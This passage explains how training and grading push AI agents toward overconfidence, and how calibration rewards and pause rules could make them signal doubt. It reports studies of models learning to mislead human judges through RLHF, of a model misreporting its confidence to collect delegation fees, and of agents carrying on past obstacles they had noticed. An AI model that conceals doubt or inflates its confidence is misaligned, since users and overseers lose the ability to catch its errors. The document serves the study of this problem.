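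She should also adjust the interval as she learns. If she finds an error and now thinks 20% of steps are faulty, the formula gives about seven steps between checks. If good evidence shows that only 1% are faulty, it gives about 32, so one check halfway through and one at the end would be enough. She should keep the final check however reliable the agent becomes, because it takes only five minutes and could prevent every member of the gym from being sent a wrong bill.

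## Training assistants to signal doubt and hand back control

Under the developer's schedule, she decides when to check the billing agent's work. She could check less often if the agent stopped at step 7 and wrote that it had found no rule for refunds. Whether an agent does this depends largely on what its training rewarded, and common training methods favour sounding sure and carrying on.

### Why training favours the confident answer

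A language model first learns to predict text, and its makers then train it further on feedback. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they would choose. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so quirks in people's preferences can affect how the assistant expresses itself.

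Zhou, Hwang and colleagues studied raters' choices between answers in data from 2023 and earlier. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and phrases like "I'm certain" were slightly more common in the answers they rejected. A public reward model trained on these data gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. A model that learns from such scores will mostly drop its hedges and make plain statements, which readers take as near-certain.

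The bias is stronger when confidence is stated as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached high and low confidence scores to copies of the same answer. The reward models they tested consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was the worse one in its benchmark pair.

Newer reward models still penalize expressions of doubt, even in wrong answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the leader of a public ranking. A good reward model should score a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer lowest. All five scored plain wrong answers above the same answers with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. When the researchers hedged the right answers, the models' accuracy in picking them fell by 22.6% on average.

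Fein and colleagues also found a fairly simple way to reduce this bias. They averaged the differences between a reward model's internal representations of hedged and plain answers to find a "hedging" direction, then removed that component before the model computed its score. The corrected models gave higher scores to plain wording on questions where they could pick the right answer, and to hedged wording where they couldn't. Their accuracy on a general benchmark did not fall significantly, so makers of assistants can reduce the bias and still use reward models.

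Grading also encourages overconfidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way. One of them, SWE-bench, uses real software problems and counts a coding agent's change as correct if it passes the software's tests. The agent gets no credit for saying which part it doubts or for asking what the user wants.

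Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and penalising wrong answers by *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then earns

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

by answering, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, and at 90% it is 9. They want established benchmarks to adopt this rule. In their view, adding another specialised test of honesty would do little while the tests that developers compete on still reward guessing.

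### When people reward what looks right

A preference for plain wording does limited harm if raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, training on their approval might teach a model to give answers that only look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 35 people who had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long story, and ten students who had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges saw output from models before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

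| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, model of general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' performance on the tasks. The students worked at least as hard on the programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them and running slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the students wrote. This evidence suggests that training can make unnoticed errors more common.

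Later work has weakened the evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment. The training software had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions, and the reward model never saw the story. Under those conditions, a model can learn little except how to argue persuasively.

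Chandna and colleagues fixed both faults for the reward based on chat preferences, using a newer model that could take in the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen slightly as the reward rose. When they put the faults back and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the faults may not explain the whole original result. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they looked only briefly at the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

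They accept that training on human approval can reward an assistant for misleading people, but think the original experiment exaggerated the effect. Their own results suggest that the effect depends on whether the judge can check the answer. A judge who hasn't read the story can reward only how convincing an answer is, not whether it is right. A developer who approves a function without testing it is in much the same position, so her approval would be a poor training signal even if she gave it in good faith.

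### A reward for honest confidence

Training can also reward confidence directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had a model give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

The squared term is the *Brier score*, which forecasters have used since 1950. The penalty is small when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong.

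Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states a confidence of 0.60, its reward is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36. If it states 0.95, its reward is almost 1 when right but −0.90 when wrong, an average of 0.24. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward would average 0.60 in both cases, so it would not favor the accurate figure.

In general, a model that states confidence *q* and has probability *p* of being right scores *p*² − (*q* − *p*)² on average. Stating *q* = *p* always gives the highest average score, *p*², which rises as the answer becomes more likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score zero, so the scoring gives no incentive to produce one.

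Under some other ways of scoring confidence, a model can score higher by being wrong on purpose. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer given with an honest 60% confidence would score about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so doubt was often warranted. The table compares this model with a version trained on right-or-wrong rewards.

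| | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward including confidence |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other datasets: ECE | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Six other datasets: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Calibration and discrimination both improved with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to reason about its doubts lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

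On unfamiliar datasets, the method still left a calibration error of 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. An AUROC of 0.69 also means that many wrong answers got higher confidence than right ones. The model was answering single questions, whereas someone supervising an agent needs a useful warning partway through a job.

### Predicting how the whole job will end

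Hathidara extended the idea to agents in 2026. After each action, the agent states the chance that its current attempt will eventually succeed. Earlier methods mostly trained confidence on whether the current answer or step was correct. In a long task, many steps can lead to the goal, so it is often unclear whether a single step is right, but the final result can be checked.

In training, the agent tries each task six times. Every step of an attempt gets the label *Y*, which is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. A step with stated confidence *c* then earns

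1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

When an attempt fails, stating 30% earns a score of 0.91 and stating 90% earns 0.19. The training favours steps that beat the average for that task, both in the final result and in this score. A small extra reward keeps the agent from always answering close to 0% or 100%, or encourages it to vary its estimates.

Hathidara tested four versions of the reward on a 7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks by typing commands.

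| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20% | 19–20% |
| AUROC over the first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| ECE over all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Success rate for the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 56–66% |

The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so much of the calibration gain came from learning that attempts usually fail. The improvements in AUROC and in the most confident steps are better evidence that the agent learned to tell which attempts were likely to succeed.

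Training raised the AUROC of the agent's confidence as a predictor of success from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 on recordings of earlier runs in three environments. But in two of the environments, step number and output length predicted success at least as well as the agent's confidence did. After Hathidara adjusted for both, the trained agent's confidence still predicted success, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.81.

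In ALFWorld, the agent became better at recognising hard tasks but not at recognising failing attempts. In a second environment, TextWorld, it also became better at telling failing attempts from successful ones during the first three steps, but not over the whole run. This may be partly because of how the training labels steps. If the billing job fails because of a mistake at step 7, steps 1 to 6 get the same label as the mistake. The agent learns that jobs like this tend to fail, but not which step caused the failure.

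Silent errors are also a problem for both methods. If the test data contain no refunds, the faulty billing job counts as a success, and the training rewards the agent for being confident in it. Scoring rules train an agent to report accurately how likely its work is to pass the grader, so they can't teach it to doubt errors that the grader misses.

### How the user will take a message

People have to judge risk from an agent's words, which they may read differently from how the model uses them. Training can account for this by scoring what a listener concludes. Damani and colleagues describe one such method, by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), which rewards a speaker model based on how confident a listener infers it to be.

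The Brier reward could be applied to progress messages by setting *q* to the confidence that readers infer. Suppose the billing agent has a 60% chance of having the totals right, and readers take "Charge totals complete" to mean 95% and "Totals pass the tests, but I haven't tried a refund" to mean 60%. The average reward is then 0.24 for the short message and 0.36 for the longer one. Such training could correct overconfidence in plain statements, which a reward for stated percentages would not.

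A reward based on a listener's reactions must still depend on whether the agent's work is right. If the reward rose whenever the listener believed the agent, it would train the agent to persuade. The listener also has to resemble the people who will use the agent. For instance, a reward based on English speakers' reactions might produce hedges that Japanese speakers tend to overlook.

### Asking before guessing

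An agent may be sure of its code and unsure of what the user wants. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Their theory of errors does not cover such cases, because nothing in the question or the answer reveals the mistake. The refund problem could be similar, since a gym might handle refunds in a separate system. The agent could find out by asking the developer, but not by reasoning harder about the function.

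Right-or-wrong grading gives an agent no reason to ask questions. If a request has two equally likely readings, guessing scores 0.5 points on average and asking scores nothing. A grader could instead let the agent ask a simulated user, then score the finished work and subtract a small penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.1, asking once and then getting the work right would score 0.9, so the agent would ask. If it were already 95% sure what the user meant, guessing would score 0.95 on average, so it would carry on without asking.

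A similar reward could teach an agent when to pause for a check. The developer needs 2 minutes to check a step and loses 40 if she misses an error. If the agent continues past a sound step, she saves 2 minutes. If it continues past a faulty one, she loses 38 minutes more than if it had paused, which is 19 times as much. The agent would therefore get 1 point for continuing past a sound step, −19 for continuing past a faulty one and 0 for pausing. It scores highest by continuing only when it is more than 95% sure the step is sound. Kalai and colleagues propose this rule, with *t* set at 95%, and it matches the developer's 5% threshold for checking.

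Rewarding agents for pausing matters because an agent may recognise a problem without stopping. The GPT-5.5 agent described earlier usually identified the obstacle in an impossible task, but often carried on anyway. Asking may also prevent harm, since agents that consulted the user overstepped their instructions less often, though that comparison was not randomised. None of the training experiments described here measured whether users corrected errors sooner when an agent had learned to ask or pause.

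### When the agent gains from being trusted

Even an agent that can estimate its chances well may not report them honestly. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, but can report either. The user then decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. If she does it herself, she doesn't learn whether the agent would have succeeded.

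Arghal and colleagues prove that consistently honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game, because an agent seeking fees would have a reason to depart from it. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

In the next experiment, a language model played the agent and was told its true chance of success each time. It still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. In another experiment, the model had to estimate its own chances on multiple-choice maths questions, first when asked directly and then as a player in the game.

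| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence on right answers minus that on wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The incentive doubled the model's overconfidence and halved the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers. The error rate among its most confident answers rose from about 13% to 26%. People can learn to discount constant overconfidence, but they can't recover information that is missing from the reports. The researchers calculated that a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Knowing exactly how the agent misreported its confidence would recover less than a third of that loss.

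In these experiments, the incentive came from the prompt rather than from training, and a mathematical rule stood in for the user. They show that a model can distort its confidence when given an incentive to, but not that today's coding agents do so in real use.

Ordinary training could create a similar reason if it rewarded agents for finishing without interruption. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a finished job that passes grading and loses 0.2 each time the user interrupts. It estimates a 40% chance that its totals are wrong. The user interrupts 60% of the time if the agent reports this doubt and 10% of the time if it sounds sure. When she interrupts, she repairs any error.

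| Message | Expected cost of interruptions | Chance that an error remains |
|---|---|---|
| Honest doubt | 0.12 | 16% |
| False confidence | 0.02 | 36% |

A falsely confident message avoids 0.10 points in interruption penalties but makes a remaining error 20 percentage points more likely. If the grader finds every remaining error, an honest message scores 0.10 points higher overall. If it finds half of them, the two messages score the same, and if it finds fewer, the falsely confident message scores higher. A company that reasonably wants agents to need less help could therefore unintentionally teach them to conceal doubt if its tests miss too many errors.

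### The costs of doubt

An agent that often expresses doubt can also lead people to reject correct advice. In the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, people rejected correct advice far more often when it came with low confidence. When the simulated assistant in the study by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues hedged on five right answers, participants made the right choice in only 66% of those rounds. Hedges are also less useful from an assistant with a history of confident mistakes. Participants who had seen such mistakes relied on 9% of its hedged answers, all of which were wrong, compared with 3% in an earlier test without confident mistakes.

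If an assistant asks too many questions, people can go back to approving by reflex. In the earlier example, the billing agent sends hesitant messages at 65 of every 1,000 steps, including 20 of the 100 faulty ones. If it pauses at each of these messages, the developer gets about two pauses in a thirty-step job. Suppose further training makes it hesitate at 300 of every 1,000 steps, including 60 of the faulty ones. She then gets nine pauses per job, and each has a 20% chance of involving an error, well above her 5% threshold.

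The extra pauses help her only if she keeps paying attention to them. If she properly examines fewer than a third of them, she will catch fewer than 20 errors, which is worse than if she examined every pause from the quieter agent. Anthropic's testers lost slightly more than two-thirds of their initial alertness, but only after 50 prompts. Nine relevant questions in an hour may therefore be tolerable, but fifty probably would not be.

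Users may also prefer an assistant that doesn't bother them, and the raters who marked hedges down could choose a competitor's product. A specific doubt should be easier to accept than a general one, because "I haven't tried a refund" gives the developer something to test, while "I may be wrong" applies to every step. Training could encourage specific doubts by rewarding an expression of doubt only when it helps someone find an error.

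### What training should aim for

Calibration alone is too weak a training target. An agent can be well calibrated without helping anyone choose which run to inspect, and simple rescaling can often correct calibration after training. Discrimination, the ability to tell failing attempts from successful ones, is harder to add later, so it deserves more of the training effort, particularly for attempts at the same task.

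An agent whose confidence separates its likely successes from its likely failures must still decide when to stop. A scoring rule penalises errors in confidence by their size, whether or not they change what the user does. If the agent states 70% confidence when its true chance of success is 60%, the error adds 0.01 to its expected Brier penalty, but the developer checks the work either way. If it states 97% when the true chance is 93%, the error adds only 0.0016, about a sixth as much, but the developer skips a check she should make, because a 7% risk of failure looks like 3%.

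This favours scoring an agent ultimately on whether it hands back control when a check would be worth the user's time. The agent still needs some ability to predict where it may be wrong, so that it can pause at the right steps. The exact reward may matter little for learning to make those predictions. In Hathidara's tests on recorded shopping tasks, six confidence rewards, including one based on decisions, produced AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without a confidence reward.

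The main danger of training an agent to signal doubt is that it could learn to influence whether the user steps in instead of informing her. Rewarding the agent when she lets the work continue would encourage bluffing, and rewarding it when she steps in would encourage needless alarms. It would be safer to reward the agent for reducing the total time she spends on checks, questions and repairs, and to have a separate grader look for errors she missed. The grader would have to use tests the agent has not seen, including planted errors that trigger no warning, because otherwise the agent could still be rewarded for hiding its doubts.

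Kalai and colleagues argue that basing rewards on the actual harm from errors is difficult in practice because that harm differs between tasks and users. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions, which suits agents well. Training could vary the threshold from task to task so that the agent learns to follow whichever one it is given. A developer could then ask the agent to pause if it is less than 95% confident while writing code she can easily change, or less than 99% confident before emailing anyone.
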